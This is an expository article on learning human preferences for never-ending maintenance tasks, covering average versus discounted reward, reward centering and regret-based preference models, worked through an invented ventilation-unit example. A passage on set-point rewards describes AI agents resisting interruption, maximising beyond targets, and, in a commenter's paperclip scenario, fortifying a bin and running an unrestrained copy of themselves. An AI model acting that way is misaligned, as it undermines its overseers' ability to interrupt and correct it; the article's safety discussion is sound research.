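# Learning human preferences for maintenance tasks that never end

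## Tasks without an end and how preferences are learned

A maintenance task is the job of keeping something in good condition, or within some range, for as long as anyone needs it. Examples include keeping a building comfortable, a codebase healthy, or a patient's blood sugar within safe limits. Preference learning is a family of methods that train a machine from people's judgements of its behaviour, so nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour in advance. These methods are not easy to apply to maintenance tasks. In their best-known use, training chatbots, a person compares two finished answers and picks the better one. The job of keeping a building comfortable is never finished, and much of what will keep it comfortable next winter can't be observed today.

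### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

The terms "episodic task" and "continuing task" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An episodic task ends, and the agent then starts again from a state that its earlier actions did not affect. In chess, for example, every game starts from the same position, regardless of who won the last one. A continuing task never ends, and every action can affect all later reward. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management and content recommendation as examples, since nobody can return a warehouse or an audience to its original state.

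Whether a task ends is partly a modelling choice. Simulated walking robots are usually trained in episodes that end when the robot falls. Wan and colleagues instead returned the robot to its starting position, deducted 10 points of reward and let it carry on, with everything after the fall still counting. On this continuing version, agents that had trained on it did better than agents that had trained on the episodic one. They took actions that earned more reward and accepted more falls in exchange. Modelling a breakdown as an event within the task lets an agent weigh its penalty against other rewards.

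Some continuing tasks are not maintenance. A fund manager, for example, may want more money each year. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes achievement goals, which an agent drops once it reaches them, from maintenance goals, which it must keep satisfying after it first meets them. Maintenance in this sense covers upkeep (cleaning, repairing, replacing what wears out), monitoring (keeping knowledge of a changing situation up to date) and homeostasis (keeping a quantity near a target value or range, called the set point).

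*Persistent Robotic Tasks* (Smith, Schwager and Rus, 2011) showed that the same mathematics can describe upkeep and monitoring. A robot travels around a fixed loop. At each point of the floor, some quantity grows at a constant rate p, and the robot removes it at a higher rate c while over that point. The quantity can be dust, spilled oil, or the robot's uncertainty about the temperature of a patch of ocean. If a circuit takes time T and the robot spends τ of that time over a given point, the point gathers pT per circuit and loses at most cτ, so cτ must exceed pT for the dust to decrease. A corner where dust collects slowly needs very little of the robot's time, but it still needs some, because dust growing at any constant positive rate eventually exceeds any limit.

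Smith and colleagues also proved that if any way of controlling the robot's speed keeps the dust bounded, then so does some fixed timetable that repeats on every circuit and doesn't require measuring the dust. But setting the timetable requires at least rough knowledge of the rates, which people lack in many maintenance tasks.

### State, reward and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the agent's situation, here the room temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

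The return is the total reward that the agent tries to make as large as possible. In an episodic task a plain sum will do. In a continuing task the sum has infinitely many terms, and a thermostat that is right half the time ends up with the same infinite total as one that is always right. The usual repair is a discount factor, a number γ from 0 to 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay:

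return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This sum is finite when γ is below 1 and rewards are limited in size. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. However, later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 0.003 per cent at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it maximizes only the next reward.

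*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. This assumption doesn't suit a boiler that has to work every winter. For tasks without an end, the overview replaces the sum of rewards with average reward, which is the reward per step over the indefinitely long run. Lambert describes discounting as the common practice.

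In homeostasis, discounting can determine whether a reward favours stability. One standard reward is the reduction, on each step, in the distance from the set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising deviation, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, so a patient whose blood sugar swung wildly all day and finished where it began would earn the same total as one whose blood sugar never moved. With discounting, the total is the starting distance minus a weighted sum of all the later ones, so the only way to make it large is to keep the later distances small.

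### From two clips to a trained policy

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparably simple reward for a healthy codebase. Rewards written in a hurry tend to have loopholes, which the agent then finds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes the standard alternative, which is to learn from preferences. Two research groups proposed this independently in 2011, and work from 2017 on combined it with deep neural networks.

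The agent acts for a while, at first more or less at random, and the system stores what happened. The system then shows an evaluator (called a trainer in some studies) two short clips of the stored behaviour, known as trajectory segments. The evaluator picks the better clip. *RENEW* (2026) records the answer as 0 or 1 depending on the winner, or as 0.5 for a tie.

Next comes the reward model, a function that assigns a reward to each step of behaviour. It is usually a neural network, and it starts out knowing nothing about the evaluator's wishes. A clip's score R is the sum of the rewards the model gives to its steps, with or without discounting. To connect scores with choices, the method needs a preference model, an assumption about how an evaluator's choice between two clips depends on the underlying reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

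P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point more than B, the evaluator should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores three points more, about 95 per cent of the time. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the clips have similar scores. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

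A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy, treating the model's output as the real reward. The system cuts new clips from the improved policy's behaviour, evaluators judge them, and the cycle repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model is fitted to predict comparisons but used to train an agent, so a model that predicts comparisons well can still lead to a poor policy.

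Because the formula uses only the difference in scores, no number of comparisons can fully determine the reward. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change how two clips of equal length compare. In an episodic task, this constant changes the problem because longer episodes collect more of it. In a continuing task, it raises every policy's reward equally, but it can still impair training. Wan and colleagues found that all the standard deep learning algorithms they tested did poorly on continuing tasks when the rewards shared a large offset.

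### What a finish line provides

An ending makes this procedure easier in three ways, most obviously by providing an outcome to judge. Someone who cannot follow a chess game can still see who won it. Lambert describes reward models for mathematics whose training labels record only whether the final answer was correct. Building maintenance has no final outcome to judge, only the building's current condition, and a good condition today may result from good care or from putting off every repair.

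Researchers easily overlook the convenience of resets because their software performs them automatically. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can replenish resources, undo changes to the environment, and rescue the agent from a bad situation. A maintenance agent should be doing all of this itself. If a reset refills the stockroom every night, no one finds out whether the agent would have let it run empty.

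Wan and colleagues measured how much algorithms depend on resets. They trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robots without resets, for 3 million steps per run and ten runs each. On three of the five robots, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. They then added random resets, with a chance per step of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. For a swimming robot, the final reward of the SAC algorithm improved by 1,384 per cent. This comparison uses the best of the three reset rates, which slightly overstates the benefit of resets but is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

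Without resets, a humanoid that had to stand up got stuck in one poor posture because it did not explore enough to leave it. A reset would have freed it. The swimmer's body kept turning in the same direction until one angle reached −50 radians, about eight full turns, which was outside the range of the algorithm's earlier data. When the researchers removed full turns from the angle measurement, SAC's performance improved by 1,027 per cent, still without resets. A program supplied the reward in these experiments, so the problems arose without any human judgement being involved.

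Tasks that end also have a natural length. A game has a beginning and an end, so an evaluator can compare one whole game with another. Chatbot training is the simplest case. Lambert explains that one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, usually with no discounting, and that the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. In a continuing task, somebody has to choose where each clip begins and how long it lasts, because the task itself does not determine either. If two clips differ in length, the longer one has more steps over which to add up reward, so the comparison mixes how well the agent did with how long the clip was.

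### Agents that keep their past

Until recently these were mostly problems for robots and heating systems. Software agents built on language models worked in separate episodes, in which they took a task, used some tools, returned a result and kept no memory of it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes how agents are moving away from this pattern. It calls an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on what it has kept from earlier interactions, whether or not it runs continuously. One example is a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. Keeping such records carries risks, since a stored password can go on granting access after the user meant it to lapse, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence. These records are a slow-decaying state, a condition that worsens too gradually for a short observation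 to reveal. The survey found more research on accumulating and retrieving them than on correcting or discarding them.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes long-horizon tasks, which may take many hours but stop when their objective is resolved, from long-lived settings, which outlast any one objective. Writing a report is a bounded job, while correcting the preference that will govern all future reports is maintenance, even if it takes only a minute.

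Consumers can already buy such agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as each having its own cloud computer. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan. OpenAI checks their performance with an evaluation named LifeVal, and Forlini's examples from it are booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. These tasks all end, so a high score on them doesn't show whether the user's inbox will be in order six months later.

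### The ventilation unit

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example small enough to work out by hand. An agent looks after a ventilation unit, and each day it either runs the unit or cleans its filter.

- A day of running earns a reward of 1, whatever the state of the filter, and raises the filter's wear by one.
- Cleaning takes a day, earns 0 and sets the wear back to 0.
- When the wear reaches 20, the unit breaks. The running day that brings it to 20 still earns its 1. Repair then takes ten days at a reward of 0, after which the wear is 0 and the agent carries on.

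The state is the current wear or, while the unit is broken, the number of repair days left. The task has no last day.

A careful policy runs the unit for 19 days, cleans it on the 20th, and starts again, so the unit never breaks. A neglectful policy never cleans the unit, which runs for 20 days, breaks, and spends ten days in repair before the cycle repeats.

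## Average reward as the objective for continuing tasks

The careful policy for the ventilation unit earns 19 every 20 days, or 0.95 a day. The neglectful policy earns 20 every 30 days, or about 0.667 a day. Over unlimited time both totals would be infinite, so we can rank the policies by their daily averages but not by their totals.

The average reward of a policy, which the technical literature also calls its gain, is the limit of expected reward per step:

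average reward = limit, as n grows, of expected (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

In a task like this one, the limit doesn't depend on where the agent starts. If the unit is already broken when the agent takes over, the first month's rewards are lower, but the careful policy's long-run average is still 0.95.

### What each state is worth

An average rates a whole policy. To choose today's action, the agent also needs to know how good a position each action would leave it in. The differential value of a state (also called the bias) supplies this. It is the expected sum, over all future steps, of the reward minus the average:

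differential value = expected (r₁ − average) + (r₂ − average) + …, starting from that state

Under the careful policy, a day of running earns 1, which is 0.05 above the average, and raises wear by 1, so each increase of 1 in wear must lower the state's value by 0.05. If a clean filter has a value of 0, a wear of 10 has a value of −0.5 and a wear of 19 has a value of −0.95. Cleaning then earns 0, which is 0.95 below the average, and brings the value back to 0. A unit that has just broken earns 0.95 less than the average each day for ten days, so its value is −9.5.

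Giving a clean filter a value of zero is a convenience. In a strict cycle, the running total from a clean filter never settles, because it keeps climbing to 0.95 and dropping back to 0. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, use a definition that takes the long-run average of this total. That definition gives a clean filter a value of 0.475 and raises every other state's value by the same amount. This doesn't change what the agent should do, which depends only on the differences between states' values.

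At a wear of 19, cleaning gives 0 − 0.95 + 0 = −0.95, while running gives 1 − 0.95 − 9.5 = −9.45. Cleaning is better by 8.5, so each breakage loses as much reward as eight and a half days of running earn.

An agent that discounts future reward gives up a reward of 1 today by cleaning, and avoids losing ten days of running to a breakage. It values those days at γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰, which is less than 1 when the discount factor γ is below about 0.5. In that case, the agent prefers to run until breakage.

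Few people would set γ that low, but the example is an easy case because the penalty starts the next day. Suppose instead that skipping a job today caused a ten-day failure a year from now. At γ = 0.99, with one step per day, those ten lost days would count for about a quarter of a day's reward now, so the agent would skip the job. The agent would do the job only if γ were above about 0.994.

### A constant that comparisons cannot fix

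Discounted values and differential values are closely related. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, build on a result that David Blackwell published in 1962:

discounted value ≈ average reward / (1 − γ) + differential value

The error in this approximation goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For the careful policy at γ = 0.99, the first term is 95 in every state. The exact discounted values are 95.46 for a clean filter and 94.51 for a wear of 19. The filter's condition therefore changes the value by only about 1, while the constant 95 doesn't affect any decision. If a neural network's estimates are off by 1 per cent in some states, the error can hide the difference between a clean filter and a filthy one. At γ = 0.999 the constant grows to 950, while the range stays about the same.

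Adding a constant c to every reward makes this worse, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. With γ = 0.99, an extra 10 per step adds 1,000.

A reward model can easily add a constant to the reward at every step. Comparisons of equal-length clips give no information about this constant, so its size depends on arbitrary details of how the model was fitted. People who reward an agent directly can also introduce an offset, since they tend to give more positive than negative reward.

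In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward at least does not change which policy is best. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the ventilation example means that running earns −1 and cleaning or repair earns −2. The careful policy then averages −1.05 and the neglectful one −1.333, and the gap between them does not change.

Suppose the task were episodic and ended when the unit broke. With the original rewards, neglect would earn a total of 20, while the careful policy would go on earning forever. With the shifted rewards, neglect would total −20 and the careful policy would lose reward forever. The best policy would then be to break the unit as soon as possible, because the shift penalizes staying in the episode. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit. Adding 1 to every reward makes all routes score 0, so the agent has no reason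 to leave.

### Reward centering in simulation

Naik and colleagues' remedy, reward centering, estimates the average reward during learning and subtracts it from every reward. An ordinary discounted algorithm then learns from the differences. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards, but this estimates the average reward of the policy collecting the data, which may differ from the policy being learned. In one small test, the true average was 0.25 and the running average settled near 0.5. Their preferred version adjusts the estimate using the same prediction errors that update the values, and it came much closer to the true average.

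They tested this version with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on several continuing problems. In one, the agent decides which jobs to admit to a limited set of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on a job's priority. Without centering, the learned values grew from about 5 to about 1,434 as the discount factor γ rose from 0.5 to 0.999, and performance fell when γ was high. With centering, the values never exceeded about 0.5 and performance did not fall much. Adding a constant of −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all rewards made ordinary Q-learning behave very differently depending on the constant, but hardly changed the centered version.

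Results were similar for steering a puck to moving targets and for balancing a pendulum. In a fruit-catching game, the ordinary algorithm performed well at high discount factors until the researchers shifted the rewards.

These are small problems, but Wan and colleagues repeated the exercise on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots and four deep learning algorithms. They measured success as improvement over random behaviour. Without centering, adding 100 to every reward removed between 55 and 96 per cent of that improvement on a running robot called HalfCheetah. On a walking humanoid, three of the four algorithms ended up worse than random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt as well, and on the same humanoid it reduced the improvement by between 42 and 75 per cent. On the swimming robot, however, two algorithms improved by around 700 per cent.

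Centering removed the harm from constant offsets. It also raised the reward collected during training, with the rewards left unshifted:

| Algorithm | Mean improvement, 15 robot tasks | Mean without the swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

The second column is recalculated from the results for individual tasks. SAC's large mean comes almost entirely from the swimmer task, where it improved by 2,273 per cent. The DQN algorithm gained about 11 per cent on average across six Atari games.

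With centering, a discount factor close to 1 did much less harm in the larger tasks than without it, but the harm was still noticeable in many of them, unlike in the small problems. A program supplied the reward in all these experiments, so they don't test whether centering helps with an offset left over from fitting a reward model. It should help just as much there, since the harm comes from the offset itself. Centering would not correct a reward model that ranks behaviour wrongly.

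### Is discounted reward an objective at all?

Reward centering keeps the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm. Five years earlier, an overlapping group (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) had argued in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting fails to define what the agent should be looking for in continuing tasks.

An optimisation problem needs a single number for each candidate, so that any two can be compared. Discounting gives a policy a separate value for each state. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large problems have too many states for that, so agents use function approximation, which represents a policy by a compact formula such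 as a neural network. The formula can't express every policy, and it usually can't express the optimal one. Among the policies it can express, one may have a higher value in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't rank them.

The ventilation unit shows the problem if its wear sensor is removed. The controller can no longer wait for a wear of 19, so it has to follow the same rule every day, perhaps with an element of chance. Compare never cleaning with cleaning on a random one day in five, at γ = 0.9:

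| Policy | Value from a clean filter | Value from a wear of 19 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never clean | 9.17 | 3.88 | 0.667 |
| Clean one day in five, at random | 7.98 | 4.24 | 0.782 |

Neither policy is better in both states. With the sensor in place, the careful policy beats both from either state at this discount factor, so the problem did not arise. Average reward still gives a single ranking, with cleaning first.

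One response is to combine the values of all the states into one weighted sum, but this requires choosing the weights. Weighting by the starting state would favour never cleaning, because a new unit has a clean filter, and the first few weeks would permanently determine how the unit is treated. Naik and colleagues object that a continuing task may never return to its starting state, so that state should get no special weight.

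Another option is to weight each state's discounted value by how often the policy visits that state. The weighted sum then equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so it ranks policies in the same order as average reward does, whatever γ is. Any other weights are extra information that somebody has to supply.

Naik and colleagues argue that the discount factor still matters despite this equivalence, because common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state and never compute the weighted sum. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. With a low γ, it keeps taking the 1 and earns a lower average reward than it could.

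They also reject simply setting γ very high. In any finite problem, discounting gives the best average reward once γ exceeds some threshold, but that threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Learning also becomes unstable as γ approaches 1.

Later comparisons accept much of this and add practical reasons to keep discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that the theory of discounting holds however the states connect, and that a lower γ makes estimates less noisy. Discounting also makes the standard value update a contraction, which means each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates must converge. Average reward offers no such guarantee, and *Bridging the Gap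 Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) describes its learning theory as still less developed for this reason.

The threshold can also be low. It was about 0.83 in Dewanto and Gallagher's experiment with a 25-by-25 grid, where Q-learning reached the best average reward faster with γ near that value than with a higher γ. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, agree with Naik's group overall but allow that discounted algorithms can do well with γ close to 1, particularly when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

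*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also offers a partial theoretical reply. It scores each policy in a restricted, finite set by a single discounted number and proves that the same policy is best for every γ close enough to 1. It studies language models solving problems, a task that ends, so the choice of starting state raises fewer objections there.

The replies show that discounted algorithms often find policies with a high average reward. That is a good reason to use these algorithms, but it doesn't justify discounted value as a definition of success in a continuing task. Wan and colleagues train discounted algorithms and score them by average reward. Others have dropped discounting altogether. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), for example, cites the 2019 argument and adopts average reward in a simulation of price-setting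 programs. For maintenance, the practical difficulty with discounting is that the slowest form of decay determines how high γ has to be, and people know least about that form.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent lets the ventilation unit break ten times and is careful ever after. Its average reward is 0.95, the same as if it had been careful from the start, even though those ten breakages matter a good deal to the people in the building. Any finite number of breakages would give the same result, because a finite loss averaged over an unlimited number of days is zero. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) describes this as the main difference from discounting, which weights early losses more heavily. Boone and Tuynman call average reward "often too asymptotic".

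Kazemi and colleagues use this property to train agents to meet requirements written in a formal language. They consider only requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "keep cleaning the filter again and again", which an agent can still meet after neglecting the filter for a year. Rules that must never be broken, such as "never let the wear reach 20", need a different approach because a single violation is permanent.

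Irreversible damage is another problem, because algorithms that learn to maximise average reward typically need every state to be reachable from every other. For this reason, Wan and colleagues left Hopper, a one-legged robot that cannot stand up again after a fall, out of their tasks without resets. No algorithm can guarantee a good policy in such a task, because an agent that learns by trial and error may do permanent damage before it learns how much that damage reduces its reward.

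Even with full knowledge, average reward can fail to separate good care from bad. If nobody can repair the unit and it will eventually fail permanently under every policy, the reward after the failure is 0 forever, so every policy averages 0. A policy that keeps the unit running for twenty years then has the same average as one that ruins it in twenty days. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem in any task that inevitably leads to a final state with no reward. It would affect the care of anything with a limited life, including a patient.

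The standard way to break ties among the policies with the highest average reward is bias optimality, which means choosing one with the highest differential value from every state. Each breakage of the ventilation unit lowers differential value by 8.5, so ten early breakages lower it by 85, and bias optimality favors the agent that was careful from the start. If the unit must eventually fail permanently, the differential value is the total reward before it fails, so a policy that keeps it running for twenty years ranks above one that keeps it running for twenty days.

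Some policies remain tied even after this test, and a series of stricter tests follows, ending with Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and every finite problem has at least one such policy. It achieves the best average reward and also takes into account all the rewards received along the way.

Finding a policy with the best average reward by discounting requires knowing how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) derives the tightest bounds so far for two-player games, which include single-agent tasks as a special case. It also reviews an earlier guarantee that, in deterministic problems, discounting gives the best average once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³, where n is the number of states and W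 is the size of the largest reward. The ventilation unit has 30 states (20 levels of wear and 10 days of repair) and a largest reward of 1, so the guarantee requires a γ of about 0.999995, while the true threshold is about 0.5.

Such bounds have to cover the worst case, and in some stochastic problems with n states, the necessary value of 1/(1 − γ) grows on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a million for 60 states. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a γ extremely close to 1 can also defeat its own purpose, because ordinary computer precision rounds away the early differences in reward and leaves only the average reward.

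Tie-breaks are hard to apply when learning from data because they require an exact tie. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy averages 2 per step and has a good start, while another averages 2 + θ and has a poor start. The first policy is better if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly above 0. No amount of data can prove that θ is exactly 0, so a learner can never confirm that the tie-break applies.

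The algorithm treats near-ties as ties, with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulates, and its probability of recommending a wrong policy falls towards zero. But it can determine when it has enough data only if exactly one policy satisfies the equations that jointly define the optimal average reward and differential value. An agent managing a building may therefore find the best policy without being able to certify that it is the best.

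### Rewards for staying near a set point

So far the ventilation unit's reward has been a count of days of service, but much of maintenance involves keeping a quantity, such as temperature, near a set point. A reward equal to the reduction in distance from the set point on each step favours stability when the agent discounts, but fails with average reward. Its average is 0 for every policy that keeps the distance within some limit, however widely the temperature swings.

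Penalising the distance itself avoids the problem. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggests a squared penalty for each quantity:

reward = −w₁(x₁ − target₁)² − w₂(x₂ − target₂)² − …

Here x is the current level of each quantity and w is its importance. Squaring the distance from the target penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total. With both weights set to 1, the penalty is 16 if one room is 4 degrees off target and another is exactly right, but 8 if both rooms are 2 degrees off. Without squaring, the penalty would be 4 in both cases.

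Pihlakas argues for set points on grounds of safety as well as accuracy. An agent told to maximise something can always do better by getting more of it, which gives it a reason to go to extremes. With a set point, too much is as bad as too little, and an agent that has reached all its targets has nothing left to gain and can rest. With several targets, excess in one can't make up for a shortage in another, just as eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

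He also expects such agents to be easier to interrupt. If the design assumes that people may change the set points, the agent has little reason to plan far ahead around the current ones or to resist when someone changes them. This argument is about incentives, and language models given set-point tasks have sometimes started maximising anyway. It also depends on how the reward treats time spent switched off. If a cold building still counts against the heating agent while it is off, the agent has a reason to avoid interruption.

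The main objection is that staying at a set point can require unlimited effort. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagines an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. Once it has them, it could always make itself slightly more certain of keeping them, for instance by building a fortress around the bin. The commenter argues that making the AI lazy might not help, because it could easily run a copy of itself without the laziness and leave the building work to the copy.

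Pihlakas accepts that this could happen and calls set points necessary for safety, without claiming that they are sufficient. He disputes that the copy would have no downside for the agent, since the agent would be responsible for what the copy did. He adds that an agent with many targets would eventually do better to stop building walls and work on something else. He also concedes in his post that means to an end, such as money or protection against future risks, can remain unbounded. He recommends diminishing returns for these, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

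He also replies that an order for 100 paperclips doesn't require the number to stay at 100, because someone will come and take them away. That answers the objection for a task that ends, but a maintenance task requires the quantity to stay where it is for as long as anyone needs it, so the incentive to guard it remains.

Average reward makes this incentive stronger. Suppose an agent could spend a year stockpiling spare filters, earning no reward during that time, and then earn 0.001 more per day forever. Maximizing average reward would favor stockpiling, even if it took a century, because a finite period of lost reward doesn't change the long-run average. With γ = 0.99, the same improvement is worth at most 0.1 in total, and the agent wouldn't give up a single day's service for it. Bias optimality doesn't help, since it only breaks ties between policies with the same average, and the stockpiling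 policy has a higher one. A recurring penalty on the stockpile, such as one based on a set point for the number of spares, would help because any excess would lower the reward every day, and therefore the average.

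## What a comparison of two short clips can reveal

Once an agent has a reward function, it can aim for a high average reward. In preference learning, the agent has to infer that function from people's choices between short clips, and a clip of a few days covers very little of a task that runs for years. What the agent can learn depends on what evaluators consider when they choose.

Two five-day clips of the ventilation unit both start at a wear of 15. In clip X the unit runs on all five days, but on the fifth its wear reaches 20 and it breaks. In clip Y the unit runs for four days and the agent cleans the filter on the fifth. An evaluator who counts days of service will pick X, while one who considers what happens after the clip will pick Y.

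### Partial return and regret

The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that evaluators count days of service. More precisely, it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

X has a partial return of 5 and Y has 4, so evaluators should choose X with a probability of 0.73.

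Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, yet most people would prefer the second.

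They propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of 0, and any other clip has a positive regret. The choice rule has the same form as before, with lower regret winning:

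P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

A good decision can turn out badly when chance affects the results. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in general as the sum of how much worse each action in the clip was, in expectation, than the best one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats judging by decisions and judging by outcomes as two separate preference models. If an agent skipped a cleaning and the unit happened to survive, only an evaluator who judges outcomes would approve of the clip.

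### Regret in a task without an end

In a continuing task, V(s) is infinite unless the agent discounts future rewards. If the objective is average reward, differential value can replace V(s). It measures how much more or less reward the agent can expect starting from a state than if it earned the long-run average at every step.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, come closest to this step. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the evaluator's estimate of the reward still to come. In the average-reward form that appears in their proofs, the score is the reward in the clip relative to the average, plus the differential value of the state in which the clip ends. They mention a term for the starting state only as a possible extension. Combining their score with the regret formula gives the following, which is an original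 derivation and not a result from either paper:

regret = differential value at the start − (partial return − clip length × average reward) − differential value at the end

When two clips have equal length, the average-reward term cancels. The choice between them then depends on the reward inside each clip, plus the differential value at its end, minus the differential value at its start.

X and Y have the same starting state, so that term cancels too. X ends with a broken unit, which has a differential value of −9.5, and Y ends with a clean filter, which has a value of 0. X therefore scores 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 and Y scores 4. Y scores 8.5 higher, so the evaluator chooses Y with a probability above 0.999. Y has a regret of 0 because it follows the careful policy. X has a regret of 8.5, the loss from one breakage.

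Differential value can be added to reward in this way because the two have the same units. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that if two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher differential value eventually pulls ahead in total reward and stays ahead. The people in the building really do lose the 8.5 in reward, but they lose it after the clip has ended.

The starting state matters when clips begin in different conditions. Suppose one clip starts with a clean filter and shows five days of running, while another starts at a wear of 19 and shows a cleaning followed by four days of running. Both agents followed the careful policy exactly, and both clips have a regret of 0. An evaluator who ignored the starting states would prefer the first clip with a probability of 0.72, in effect penalising the second agent for starting with a dirty filter.

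### Whether choices determine the reward

Even if people followed one of these models exactly, their choices might not contain enough information about their reward function. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited choices made according to it, covering every pair of clips of a given length, are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the evaluator's.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, whether or not evaluators make random mistakes. Clips containing only best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state, which is enough to define an optimal policy.

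They also prove that partial return can fail in three situations:

- **Evaluators who never make mistakes.** Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. An evaluator who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss in both cases, so the choices can't show whether to gamble. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make them more often when two clips are close in value.
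- **Tasks that can end at different times.** Choices can't fix a constant offset in the reward, and in these tasks the offset can change which policy is best.
- **Clips of a single step.** The discount factor has no effect on a one-step sum, so the choices can't reveal how much the evaluator cares about the future.

Continuing tasks avoid most of this, since the offset is harmless there and average reward has no discount factor to recover. If evaluators' mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, partial return is sufficient in principle to rank policies. An endless run of behaviour can be divided into five-day clips, and its average reward is one fifth of the clips' mean partial return. That mean is 4.75 under the careful policy and 3.33 under the neglectful one. Choices that determine every clip's partial return up to a shared constant therefore rank the policies correctly.

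This argument holds only if evaluators see clips from the whole cycle, including the ten days of repair, and choose between clips by partial return. There is evidence that they don't choose that way.

### What people weigh when they choose

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants judged the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move had a reward of −1, or −2 on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either event ended the episode. The participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, with the rewards presented as dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

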